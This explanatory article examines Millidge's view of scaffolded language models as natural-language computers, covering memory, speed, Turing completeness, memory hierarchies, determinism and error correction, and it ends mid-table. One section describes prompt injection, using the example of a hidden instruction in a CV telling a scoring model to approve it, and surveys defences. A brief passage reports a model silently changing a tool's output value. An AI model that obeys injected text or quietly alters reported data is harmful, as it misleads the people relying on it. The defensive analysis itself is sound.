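# Beren Millidge's account of scaffolded language models as natural language computers

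## The essay and its comparison between a language model and a computer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text and that people can instruct in ordinary language. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and can take into account only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Developers work around that limit by surrounding the model with ordinary code, which writes the prompts, passes on the outputs and connects the model to files, databases and other software. In the April 2023 essay *Scaffolded LLMs as natural language computers*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge called this combination a scaffolded LLM and argued that it is a new kind of general-purpose computer, which operates on text as a digital computer operates on bits.

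OpenAI had released its model GPT-4 a month earlier, and two projects had caught people's attention. AutoGPT was an open-source program that gave GPT-4 a goal and called it in a loop. The "generative agents" paper, from researchers at Stanford and Google, described a small simulated town whose 25 inhabitants each ran on an LLM and a written record of past experiences. Millidge did not think the idea behind these systems was new, but he thought GPT-4 might now follow instructions reliably enough to make them work at scale.

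Millidge was then head of research at Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, and left the following month to help found the safety organisation Apollo Research. Millidge left Apollo in July 2023 to cofound the AI developer Zyphra, and is now its chief scientist.

### The parts of the machine

The design of the generative agents reminded Millidge of the von Neumann architecture, the standard computer design, in which a processor fetches both instructions and data from one shared memory. In the essay, he matches the two designs part by part.

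| Digital computer | Scaffolded LLM | What the part does |
|---|---|---|
| Processor (CPU) | The LLM | Turns one piece of text into another |
| Working memory (RAM) | The prompt, inside the context window | Holds everything the model can use in one call |
| Disk | External memory, such as a vector database | Keeps text between calls |
| Memory controller | Retrieval rules | Pick which stored text to bring into the prompt |
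| Drivers | Plugins | Let the model operate outside software |
| Program | The scaffold | Sets the order of the calls and what goes into each |

A vector database stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can return passages close in meaning to a query. In 2023 this was the usual way to give a model long-term memory.

Millidge's "natural language processing unit" takes in and returns strings of text, as a CPU does with bits. Millidge considers the resulting machine fully general because one can write out the operations of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) in plain language. Its more modest practical appeal is that people can describe in a sentence or two many tasks that they could not specify precisely in code.

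### A book summary, step by step

One of the programs Millidge mentions is a recursive book summariser. A novel of 130,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 words, would be about sixteen times as long as GPT-4's original window of about 8,000 tokens. If the novel had 20 chapters of 6,500 tokens each, any single chapter would fit.

1. The scaffold splits the book into chapters. This is ordinary code and the model takes no part in it. The chapters sit in external memory, the machine's disk.
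2. The scaffold copies chapter 1 into a prompt, under the sentence "Summarise this chapter in about 75 words." The sentence is the instruction and the chapter is the data. Both are now in working memory, and both are simply text.
3. The model writes a summary of about 100 tokens, which is one operation of the processor. The scaffold saves the summary to a file. The next call starts with an empty window, so any detail that the summary left out is lost to the later steps unless the scaffold loads the chapter again.
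4. The scaffold repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other 19 chapters. This loop is the program. The instruction stays the same each time and only the data changes. No chapter's summary depends on another's, so the scaffold can also send all 20 calls at once.
5. The scaffold loads the 20 summaries, about 2,000 tokens in all, under a new instruction: "Combine these into one summary of the book." What the model produced as output in step 3 is now its data. One more call gives the finished summary.

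If the chapter summaries together were too long for the context window, the scaffold would summarise them in groups and then summarise the results, making the procedure recursive. The retrieval rule here is trivial: take the next chapter. A scaffold that answered questions about the novel would need a more selective rule, such as searching for the ten passages closest in meaning to the question.

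The programmer fixes the order of the summariser's steps beforehand, so the summariser is not an agent. An agent is a scaffolded LLM that pursues a goal by choosing actions in a loop, as AutoGPT did. Millidge wrote "scaffolded" instead of "agentized", a word from another post of the time, because a scaffolded LLM need not be an agent. He saw agents, which were fashionable in April 2023, as one natural abstraction among others, suited to a particular type of task.

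### Tokens as bits, calls as operations

Two common measures of a digital computer are its RAM and the number of operations it performs per second. Millidge proposed an equivalent of each for language models. For memory, the essay counts one token as one bit, so GPT-4's context window of 8K tokens is equivalent to 8 kbit of RAM, and the forthcoming 32K window to 32 kbit. Millidge compared these amounts of memory to that of the Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982.

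Millidge measures speed in natural language operations (NLOPs) per second. One NLOP is a model call that performs one task, which he sets "for the sake of argument" at about 100 generated tokens. GPT-4 ran at roughly 1 NLOP per second and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 10. The book summary above takes 21 NLOPs, so GPT-4 would need about 21 seconds to run the calls one after another, or about two seconds if the first 20 ran in parallel (ignoring the time the model needs to read its prompts).

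A CPU performs billions of operations per second, but Millidge called the direct comparison unfair because a single NLOP does much more than a processor instruction. GPT-3, the 2020 predecessor of these models, has 175 billion parameters, and generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter. An NLOP of 100 tokens on a model of that size therefore takes about 35 trillion arithmetic operations. Millidge still considered the NLOP count crucial, because GPT-4's slowness held developers back more than its price did.

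The comparison with the Commodore is wrong. That machine had 64 kilobytes of memory, or 512 kbit, which is 64 times the 8 kbit figure for GPT-4. Eight kilobits is one kilobyte, the memory of the Sinclair ZX81 of 1981, so the essay's date of the early 1980s is still correct.

Millidge also posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter questioned its conversion between tokens and bits. The commenter noted that a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 10,000 to 100,000, and that it takes 13 to 17 bits to single one out. Another commenter argued that human text is so predictable that it carries perhaps 2.5 bits of information per token, and that the text inside scaffolds is even more predictable. The first figure is the space needed to store a token, while the second is how much a reader learns from it on average.

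Millidge replied that the memory of a machine working directly on meaning should be measured in that machine's basic units. A token holds far more than a bit, which for Millidge is why an NLOP is so much more powerful than a processor operation. But Millidge also conceded that tokens are probably the wrong unit, and that someone would have to work out an idealised "semantic bit". The argument is a reasonable defence of counting in tokens, but it does not justify likening the model to a Commodore, because a quantity in semantic units cannot be compared with one in bytes.

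### The same measures in late 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all released models with context windows of about a million tokens by 2025, and a million is still a fair round figure for a leading model. The size of the machine's memory then depends heavily on how many bytes one counts per token.

| Bits per token | 8K window (GPT-4, 2023) | Window of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Millidge's convention) | 1 kilobyte | about 125 kilobytes |
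| 2.5 (information in ordinary text) | 2.5 kilobytes | about 310 kilobytes |
| 16 (room a token takes up) | 16 kilobytes | 2 megabytes |

By Millidge's convention, the natural language computer now has nearly twice the memory of the Commodore 64. *The Teletype of the Future*, a newsletter essay that also treats the context window as RAM, puts its size at a few megabytes, which is about what a million tokens take up when stored as characters.

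The growth is about 125-fold, or seven doublings, whatever the conversion rate. Millidge had counted two doublings in the three years before the essay, from 2K to 8K tokens, and predicted that exponential improvement would continue for at least a few more years. For context length, the prediction was right and, if anything, cautious. A single prompt can now hold the novel in the example more than seven times over, so the five-step program needs only one call.

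The speed of a single stream of text has grown far less than memory. Large hosted models produce roughly 100 tokens per second, or 1 NLOP per second, which is the figure Millidge gave for GPT-4. The real GPT-4 was probably several times slower than that in spring 2023, so there has been some progress. Specialised chips run some models at least ten times faster than 1 NLOP per second.

These computers have large memories, and they have also improved in other ways. An NLOP in 2026 accomplishes far more than one in 2023, but counting NLOPs doesn't capture the difference. Millidge noted that NLOPs, unlike ordinary operations, differ in intrinsic difficulty, so that some need a large model and others only a small one. A count therefore treats unequal operations as equal. He acknowledges that the concept is loose, calling it "almost completely underspecified".

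Reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer, have since made the two parts of the NLOP's definition give different counts. Suppose a model writes 5,900 tokens of working and then a 100-token answer, at 100 tokens per second. That is 60 NLOPs in a minute if we count tokens, the same speed as before, but only one if we count the whole call as a single task, which makes the machine 60 times slower. Neither count measures how hard a task the machine can finish in that minute, which is what a developer would want to know.

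The memory figure should also be adjusted downward. A million-token window is the amount of text a model accepts, but the model may not reliably use a detail from the middle of that text. RAM doesn't have this problem, because every cell is equally readable.

### RAM or registers

The commenter who raised the 13 to 17 bits also doubted that the context window is RAM. A CPU has to load the contents of RAM into registers, a handful of tiny storage slots inside the processor, before it can compute on them. An LLM can use whatever is in its window directly, which makes the window look like a very large set of registers. A modern CPU has around 32 registers of 32 bits, about 1 kbit in total, while GPT-4's window held about 80 kbit at ten bits per token.

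The commenter argued that a CPU without RAM is "basically an over-engineered calculator", so engineers had to build a whole computer around it before it was much use. An LLM, however, can do a good deal of useful work with its context window alone. The commenter thought this might help explain why people waited so long after GPT-3 to begin chaining calls together.

Millidge accepted that the context window may be more like registers and said that the best way to conceive of it was unclear. Millidge's main point was that scaffolded LLMs had two levels of memory, while digital computers have many. Millidge also offered a simpler explanation of the history, which was that GPT-3 followed instructions too poorly for chains of calls to work. There had also been little time, since developers got broad access to GPT-3 only in mid-2021, a little over a year before ChatGPT.

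The commenter has the stronger argument about mechanics, because an LLM can do nothing with text outside its window, just as a CPU can do nothing with a number until it is in a register. RAM is still the more natural label, because a von Neumann machine holds instructions and data together in RAM, and a scaffolded LLM holds them together in the prompt. The window does the jobs of both registers and RAM, which no single part of a digital computer does.

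A commenter also argued that "strings in, strings out" might not last, because models were beginning to accept images, which do not convert well into text. Millidge agreed that it was an open question whether the field would settle on one standard type of data, and thought text had the advantage of being flexible and easy to combine.

### Karpathy's operating system

Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, has popularised a similar comparison. In his November 2023 talk *Intro to Large Language Models*, he described the LLM as "the kernel process of an emerging operating system", a phrase that *From Demon to OS* quotes in its reading list. The kernel is the core program of an operating system and allocates memory and processor time to the other programs. In *LLM OS*, a short guide to Karpathy's framing, the context window is again RAM, and tools such as web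 search or a calculator are the peripherals. Millidge's essay came out some months before the talk, but that does not show that Karpathy had read it.

Much of this is Millidge's table with other labels, but the model is now the kernel instead of the processor. A processor executes whatever instruction comes next, while a kernel controls what the processor runs. In his June 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy called the LLM "kind of like the CPU equivalent" and then also gave it the kernel's job of "orchestrating memory and compute for problem solving". In Millidge's scheme, the scaffold does the orchestrating.

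To summarize the book, Millidge's version has a programmer write the loop over the chapters. Karpathy's version would give the model the whole task and a tool for opening files, and the model's output would determine which chapter to read, what to note down and when to stop. The calls might be nearly identical, but the model would control the sequence of steps instead of the code.

Karpathy's names for the kinds of software make a similar comparison. Software 1.0 is code that people write, and Software 2.0 is the learned weights of a neural network. In Software 3.0, the prompt is the program, and the programming language is English. Shawn Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, disagrees with the last definition. He defines Software 3.0 as code and models working together, and says this is why engineers who build with models have outperformed those who only write prompts. Wang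 doesn't mention Millidge, but he agrees with him that the program includes the scaffold.

Karpathy has given the LLM different roles in the comparison. *From Demon to OS* also cites a reply he posted on March 31, 2026, which divides the system into three layers and makes the LLM the CPU, as Millidge had. Three weeks later, he was interviewed at the venture firm Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* event. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a set of notes on that interview, he now described the LLM as an interpreter (software that reads a program and carries it out line by line) and said the context window held the program. He also imagined a future in which the neural network becomes the "host process" and conventional CPUs serve as its coprocessors. That would reverse Millidge's arrangement by making the scaffold subordinate to the model.

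Millidge and Karpathy also drew different lessons about the industry. Millidge likened companies such as OpenAI to chip-makers such as Intel, with huge fixed costs, a real cost for every unit sold and fierce competition among a few survivors. He therefore predicted that they would never have the very high margins of software firms. Karpathy saw some likeness to chip factories and electric utilities, but thought operating systems were the best match, with a few closed products comparable to Windows and macOS and an open alternative comparable to Linux.

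Karpathy and Millidge also disagree about which era of computing LLMs resemble. Karpathy compares them to computers of the 1960s, because computing power is so expensive that users have to share central machines over a network, as they did with mainframes. Millidge based his estimate of the early 1980s on memory capacity.

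## Memory, instructions and programs in language model agents

Millidge argues in one sentence that the machine is fully general, because people can write out the operations of a Turing machine in plain language. That does not show that a real model would carry out those operations correctly. Three months before the essay, Dale Schuurmans, of Google Brain and the University of Alberta, had demonstrated that one model could.

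Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that a model that accepts at most 4,096 tokens can receive only a finite number of different inputs. If it always gives the same output for the same input, it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Such a machine cannot, for example, check whether the brackets in an expression match if the expression can be arbitrarily long. Schuurmans removed this limit by connecting the model to an external memory that can grow.

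### A Turing machine built from prompts

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a table of rules. For each combination of internal state and symbol, the table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can run any program that someone writes on its tape. Schuurmans chose U(15,2), which has only 15 states and two symbols, and wrote a prompt for each state. The external memory stores these prompts, the tape and the position of the head, each under its own name. Ordinary code then runs a cycle:

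1. The code fetches the current prompt from a slot named "op". Suppose it is the prompt for state A.
2. The code inserts stored values into the prompt. If the head is at cell 42 and that cell contains 0, the code puts a 0 into the text.
3. The code sends the prompt to the model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. The prompt contains worked examples and an if-then rule, and the model writes out the result: make B the next prompt, write 0, and add 1 to the head position.
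4. The code finds these assignments in the reply by simple pattern matching and stores them. Cell 42 now contains 0, the head is at cell 43, and "op" contains the prompt for state B.
5. The cycle repeats until "op" contains the word "halt".

Schuurmans kept the pattern matching simple enough for a finite automaton, so the code could not be the source of the machine's generality. Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 combinations, but one state ignores its symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model set to always pick its most probable token, and every answer was correct. Since no other prompt can come up, the simulation is exact for a computation of any length, provided the memory is large enough.

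Schuurmans, like Millidge, called the model the CPU, but his RAM is the external memory rather than the context window. The context window in his design holds only the current instruction, its examples and one symbol, so it is closer to the registers that the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

The result makes Millidge's claim credible but shows very little about the machine's practical use. Each model call performs one step of a Turing machine, so at one call per second a 540-billion-parameter network would run far slower than any computer ever sold. The result was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans could not get reliable answers to rules of the form "if, then, else".

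Later work separates generality from usefulness further. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, a 2024 paper, compared models to Lag systems, which read symbols from the front of a string and add new ones at the end. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) then found a prompt that made a Llama 4 model follow all 1,857 rules of a universal Lag system. They got the same result from untrained networks with random weights, after training a separate encoder and decoder to translate the symbols. If an untrained network can be the processor of a universal computer, universality cannot be what makes GPT-4 useful. The researchers conclude that training adds "programmability", meaning that it makes a prompt that does what one wants easier to find.

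The scaffold is still essential. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that a single transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even if it writes out intermediate steps, but that an agent with a memory, simple tools and a loop can. This is compatible with the Lag system result, because the surrounding code in that system slides a short window along a string that can grow forever, so the network never has to process the whole string at once. Millidge's claim therefore holds for a scaffolded LLM with unlimited memory, but not for the model alone. The same proviso about memory applies to a laptop, which is strictly a finite automaton because its memory is finite.

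### More levels of memory

Millidge expected designers to go beyond the two levels of memory in the systems of 2023, both inside the model and in the scaffold.

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, did so in the scaffold six months later. They borrowed from virtual memory, in which an operating system moves blocks of data between RAM and disk so that programs seem to have more RAM than the machine contains. MemGPT divides the context window into fixed instructions, a notepad for key facts and a queue of recent messages. It keeps a database of all past messages and a store for documents outside the window. When the window is about 70% full, the scaffold inserts a warning, and the model can call a function to save important facts. When the window is full, the scaffold replaces some of the messages, for example half, with a summary. The originals stay in the database, where the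 model can search for them.

The researchers tested MemGPT with questions about details from earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly when it had a summary of those sessions, and 92.5% when it used MemGPT. MemGPT had the full conversations in its database, so much of the difference comes from details missing from the summaries.

In virtual memory, when a program accesses an address that is not in RAM, the hardware raises a "page fault" and the operating system fetches the data automatically. MemGPT has no equivalent for a fact missing from the context window. If no text in the window hints that the fact is in storage, nothing prompts the model to search for it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "memory blindness". *Neural Paging* (2026) proposes learning the policy for what to load and remove, instead of writing it by hand.

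Agents now routinely replace old context with a summary, a feature called compaction. In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, the computer scientist William Waites (2026) triggered a compaction after a single message and then asked the agent whether it had been through one. The agent said no and described the summary in its window as a briefing from the start of the conversation. When Waites added a line to the window giving the number of compactions, the agent answered correctly. Waites also lets users "pin" a document so that compaction copies it word for word. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code also use a simpler method, keeping notes in text files and loading them at the start of a session.

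Millidge suggested a division within the model between text that it attends to fully and text that it attends to sparsely or only nearby. GPT-3 already alternated between layers of these two kinds in 2020. Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, has five layers that attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens for every layer that attends to the whole context window.

Another level, which Millidge did not mention, is the KV cache. It stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the model does not have to compute them again. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) liken it to a processor's cache in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, a survey that applies computer architecture to LLM systems. In *Architecting AgentOS*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a conceptual design with three levels: the KV cache, a larger store of addressable context and an external database. Caching already saves money in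 practice. According to Waites, some providers charge about a tenth of the usual price for cached text, as long as the prompt begins exactly as an earlier one did. Millidge correctly predicted a deeper memory hierarchy, although choosing what to load remains its weak point.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Millidge observed that instructions in a digital computer are bits like any others, and only convention separates them from data. He thought the same was true of instructions and data in a prompt. He took GPT-4's system prompt, a block of text in which a developer sets the rules for a conversation, as a hint that protected regions of memory would follow.

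The comparison holds for what is in memory but not for how the processor handles it. A CPU has a counter that holds the address of the next instruction, and the CPU runs whatever is there. A byte elsewhere is data until the counter reaches it. An LLM has no such counter. Every token in the window passes through the same attention mechanism, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out, and any token can influence the output.

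Text that an agent reads can therefore act as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment program that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate could hide an instruction to approve the CV in its text, and the model might follow it. David C doubts that developers will ever eliminate such attacks, because a model only predicts the next token and has no internal distinction between commands and data. Database software does have one, so programmers could enforce it once they understood SQL injection.

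Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this doubt into a theorem. Suppose that a detector examines the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to say whether the text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 when they do not overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even a perfect detector is wrong 1% of the time. The same word starts out as the same vector wherever it appears, so overlap at the input is certain. Deeper in the network, the model has also taken account of position and surrounding text, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. This is plausible, but the theorem depends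 on it. The theorem also rules out only perfect protection, and does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately or leave permissions to outside software.

Developers have worked on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize instructions from the system prompt, then the developer, the user and finally tool outputs. Other researchers add a signal to each token to mark its level of authority, as *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does. LLMON puts instructions and data in labelled blocks and trains the model to carry out only instructions named in an explicit call. Training helps a great deal. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 models, which are older than the current GPT-6.2, about 3 to 4% of attacks hidden in outside material succeeded, according to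 TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. That rate is low for a chatbot but high for an agent that reads thousands of web pages and can send email.

For this reason David C recommends ordinary code that limits what the system can do, whatever the model writes. For example, a model reading text from a stranger should have no more privileges than the stranger. Erik Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, describes a stricter form of separation, although his aim was reliability. When a weather tool returned 10,000°F, the model silently changed the figure to 100°F. Meijer's solution was to store the tool's output under a variable name and give the model only the name, so the output never enters the window and can't instruct the model. The scaffold fills in the value when it shows the answer to the user.

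Millidge was right that developers would build protected regions, but the system prompt protects only against overwriting. In MemGPT, for example, the model has no function for changing its fixed instructions. In the early 2000s, CPUs also gained a hardware setting that marks a region of memory as data and prevents the processor from running anything in it, but language models still have no reliable equivalent.

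### Parallel calls

A CPU traditionally runs its instructions one after another, but a developer can make many model calls at once. Millidge therefore expected text programs to form an expanding graph, in which each call waits only for the calls whose output it needs. Computer designers call this a dataflow architecture.

Current multi-agent systems work this way for part of a task. Claude Code starts sub-agents in parallel to investigate or review something, then collects their results. *A Typed Language for Agent Coordination* (Waites, 2026) compares this pattern to "scatter-gather" in supercomputing. Lin and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, the standard formula for the gain from parallel work. If a fraction f of a job can run in parallel on p processors, the job runs 1 / ((1 − f) + f/p) times faster. In the book summary from the previous section, 20 of the 21 calls can run at once, so with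 20 processors f is 20/21, p is 20, and the program runs 10.5 times faster. More processors would not help, because the final call has to wait for the other 20.

Many agents gain less than this, because each action depends on the result of the one before. Money is also a constraint, and Waites cites a *Forbes* investigation that found a heavy user of a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could consume up to $5,000 worth of model calls at retail prices. Agent programs also contain loops, which Millidge's graph does not allow. In one of Waites's examples, an agent drafts a cover letter, another checks it against the source material and a third scores how persuasive it is. The draft goes back if it fails the check or scores below 85. The graph can still represent these loops if one draws each repetition as a new call, and it then grows as the program runs, as Millidge said it would.

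### Languages above the prompt

Millidge compared techniques such as chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning, to the instructions of an assembly language, the lowest level at which people normally program. He regarded libraries such as LangChain as primitive compilers. "We haven't yet reached C," he wrote, referring to the language that let many programmers stop writing assembly.

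DSPy, a framework that Stanford researchers released in 2023, is close to the compiler Millidge described. The programmer declares the inputs and outputs of each model call, and the framework searches for prompt wording and examples that score well. Skills, which Anthropic introduced in 2025, are more like a software library. Each skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts. The scaffold shows the model a short description of every skill and loads the full text only when a task requires it.

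Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the user's text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the context window. The model receives only basic facts about the text, such as its length and first few lines, and writes code to examine it. That code can call a model on each slice of the text in a loop. To summarise a novel, for example, the model could write the loop over chapters itself.

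The table gives scores out of 100 for systems based on OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenCode is an ordinary coding agent, and here it had the text in a file.

| Task and input length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Compaction | OpenCode | Recursive model without sub-calls | Recursive model with sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0 | 58.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
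| Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0.0 | 70.5 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Labelling and counting nearly every line (131,000) | 44.0 | 46.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing nearly every pair of lines (32,000) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4.8 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

For the codebase and the documents, most of the benefit comes from keeping the text outside the context window. OpenCode did slightly better there than the recursive model. The sub-calls matter more when the answer depends on almost every line. In the last row, GPT-5 scored close to zero even though the 32,000 tokens fit easily into its window.

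In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the model outputs special markers to open a sub-problem and return its answer. The scaffold keeps a stack of unfinished problems, as a conventional programming language does with function calls, and the model's context contains only the problem it is working on.

These systems have functions, loops and libraries, so text programming has moved beyond the equivalent of assembly language. But the loops in Zhang's system are written in Python, and developers mostly use an existing programming language with model calls inside it. Millidge imagined a language composed of natural language operations. Meijer's proposal is closer to this idea because it embeds a form of logic programming in English sentences, so that the model's explanation of its steps is also the program.

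### A formal theory of text programs

Digital computers had a mathematical theory before anyone built them. Millidge complained that natural language computers had almost no such theory, and that nobody could say what a single operation can do or name a small set of operations from which to build all the others.

Existing theory is mostly about how calls fit together. Waites's "plumbing calculus" treats an agent as a process with typed inputs and outputs, where a type might be a piece of text or a record containing a score and a review. A few basic parts copy a stream of messages, discard it, merge it with another or wait until two messages have both arrived. Others transform or filter messages. The programmer joins these parts in sequence or in parallel, and a compiler checks before anything runs that every output matches the input it feeds. Joined parts form a new part, so a programmer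 can reuse a whole network of agents inside a larger one. Waites has also written compaction as a program in this language.

The types guarantee only the form of an output. In the cover letter example, the compiler can ensure that the checker returns a yes or no, but not that the answer is right. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) ranks agents by their kind of external memory, which is also a property of the system around the model. The 1,857 rules of the Lag system are a mathematically complete set of basic operations, but they manipulate arbitrary symbols and do not help specify a good summary. Millidge's complaint therefore still applies to the single model call.

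Lin and colleagues propose an architecture rather than a calculus. They divide every layer of the system into a probabilistic part, the model, which generates results, and a deterministic part, which schedules the work and enforces permissions. They intend this division to settle whether the model is a CPU or an operating system, the question on which Millidge and Karpathy differ. The division is a sensible description of how developers already build agents. In the same survey, Lin and colleagues propose three formulas for performance, but they call these back-of-envelope models and have not tested the predictions.

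### Context as an active part of the machine

A more basic objection is that an LLM's context does not behave like RAM. Data in RAM is inert, so a photograph in one part of memory has no effect on a sum that the processor is doing with numbers from another. In *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026), Li and colleagues argue that context is instead an "active computational substrate". They contrast a Turing machine, which reads one symbol at a time, with an LLM, which responds to its entire context at once, as if the context were a single instruction.

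The objection is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5's answers got worse as prompts grew longer, with the steepest decline on the most complex tasks. Like extra data in RAM, extra text in a prompt takes up space, but it can also make the answer worse. Missing text can change the answer too. Waites describes a user who mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sport for four hours. If compaction keeps the sport and drops the gambling problem, the model will answer a later request for betting tips differently.

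Qiao and colleagues give a mathematical reason why details might fade. In a transformer with L layers, changing any one token except the last in an n-token input changes the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1) / n, which approaches zero as n grows. This can't explain the decline users see today, because for a model with 60 layers, the bound starts to fall only when ln n exceeds 59, or at more than 10²⁵ tokens.

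This helps explain several of the designs above. Schuurmans's machine is exact because its window only ever contains one of 29 prompts. Recursive language models and sub-agents give each call its own small window, and Meijer's variables keep out text that the model does not need. All of them rely on external memory, which is inert, as Millidge's comparison with a disk implies. When the book summariser works on chapter 1, the other 19 chapters are in storage, so they cannot affect the result as they could if they were in the same prompt.

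## Unreliable operations and the division of work between model and scaffold

A short prompt makes a mistake less likely but does not rule one out. Millidge considered this unreliability the main difference between a scaffolded LLM and a digital computer. Programmers can build many layers of software on a CPU because they can trust it to execute every instruction correctly. In a long chain of model calls, however, small errors build up until the result is useless.

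Millidge's example is summarising a text, which differs from a processor instruction in three ways. It is unreliable, because the quality varies with the model and the prompt. It is underspecified, because a text has many valid summaries and nobody can say which is best. It is non-deterministic, because the same prompt can produce different summaries.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. A model that always returned the same bad summary would be deterministic but unreliable. Making a model more capable does not remove underspecification. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted.

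*From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison with the von Neumann architecture and calls the LLM a "Probabilistic CPU". It lists five differences from a silicon CPU: the LLM's outputs vary and are sometimes wrong, its instructions depend on phrasing, nobody can read its internal state, every new release replaces the processor, and its context window is unreliable memory. Xu and colleagues consider all five permanent. However, developers can remove some of the variation in outputs.

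### Non-determinism at temperature zero

An LLM gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero it takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice it often doesn't. Millidge blamed this on non-deterministic speed optimisations in CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

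In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a different explanation, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a total. On a machine that keeps seven digits, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 is 0, but 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) is 1. The lab found that the unpredictable sequence in which parallel calculations finish rarely affects the order of additions when a model generates text, contrary to a common theory.

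The main cause is that a server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software groups its additions. One user's output therefore depends on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the resulting tiny rounding difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text diverges. This happens on CPUs and Google's TPU chips as well as with CUDA.

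Millidge was right that the software groups its additions for speed, but the unpredictable part is the load on the server. Developers can make the output repeatable by grouping the additions the same way for every batch size. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), doing so slowed SGLang, a program for running models, by 34% on average, compared with the 61.5% that Thinking Machines Lab had reported. Repeatable output makes a program easier to debug, but the answers can still be wrong.

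### How errors multiply

If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single error ruins the result, a chain of s steps succeeds with probability p^s. At 99% per step, the 21 calls of the book summary all succeed 81% of the time. A chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 steps almost never does. Completing 100 steps 90% of the time requires an error rate of about 1 in 950 per step, and completing a million steps equally often requires about 1 in 9.5 million.

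A lot of real work can tolerate or recover from some errors. A small mistake in one chapter summary may not affect the summary of the book, and a coding agent can run its program and try again if it fails. Millidge still thought that long chains of operations would need "semantic" error-correcting codes, similar to the codes that repair flipped bits in computer memory.

### A million steps without an error

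Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried error correction on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^D − 1 moves for D disks, or 1,048,575 for 20. In earlier tests the researchers cite, leading models had to produce the whole list of moves, and their success rate fell to zero beyond five or six disks.

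The researchers' system, MAKER, makes a separate decision about every move:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt with the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move.
2. It sends the prompt to the model at least three times in parallel. Each reply gives the next move and the position that results.
3. It discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model has become confused.
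4. It counts identical replies as votes and asks for more until one answer leads every other by k votes.
5. It puts the winning position into the prompt for the next move.

Suppose that each vote is correct with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. This is the "gambler's ruin" problem from probability theory, and the correct answer wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). To solve the puzzle, the correct answer has to win s times in a row, so

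success = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

When p is 0.99, (1 − p)/p is 1/99. Each extra vote of lead therefore makes a wrong decision about 99 times rarer.

| Required lead (k) | Wrong decisions per step | Chance of 1,000,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

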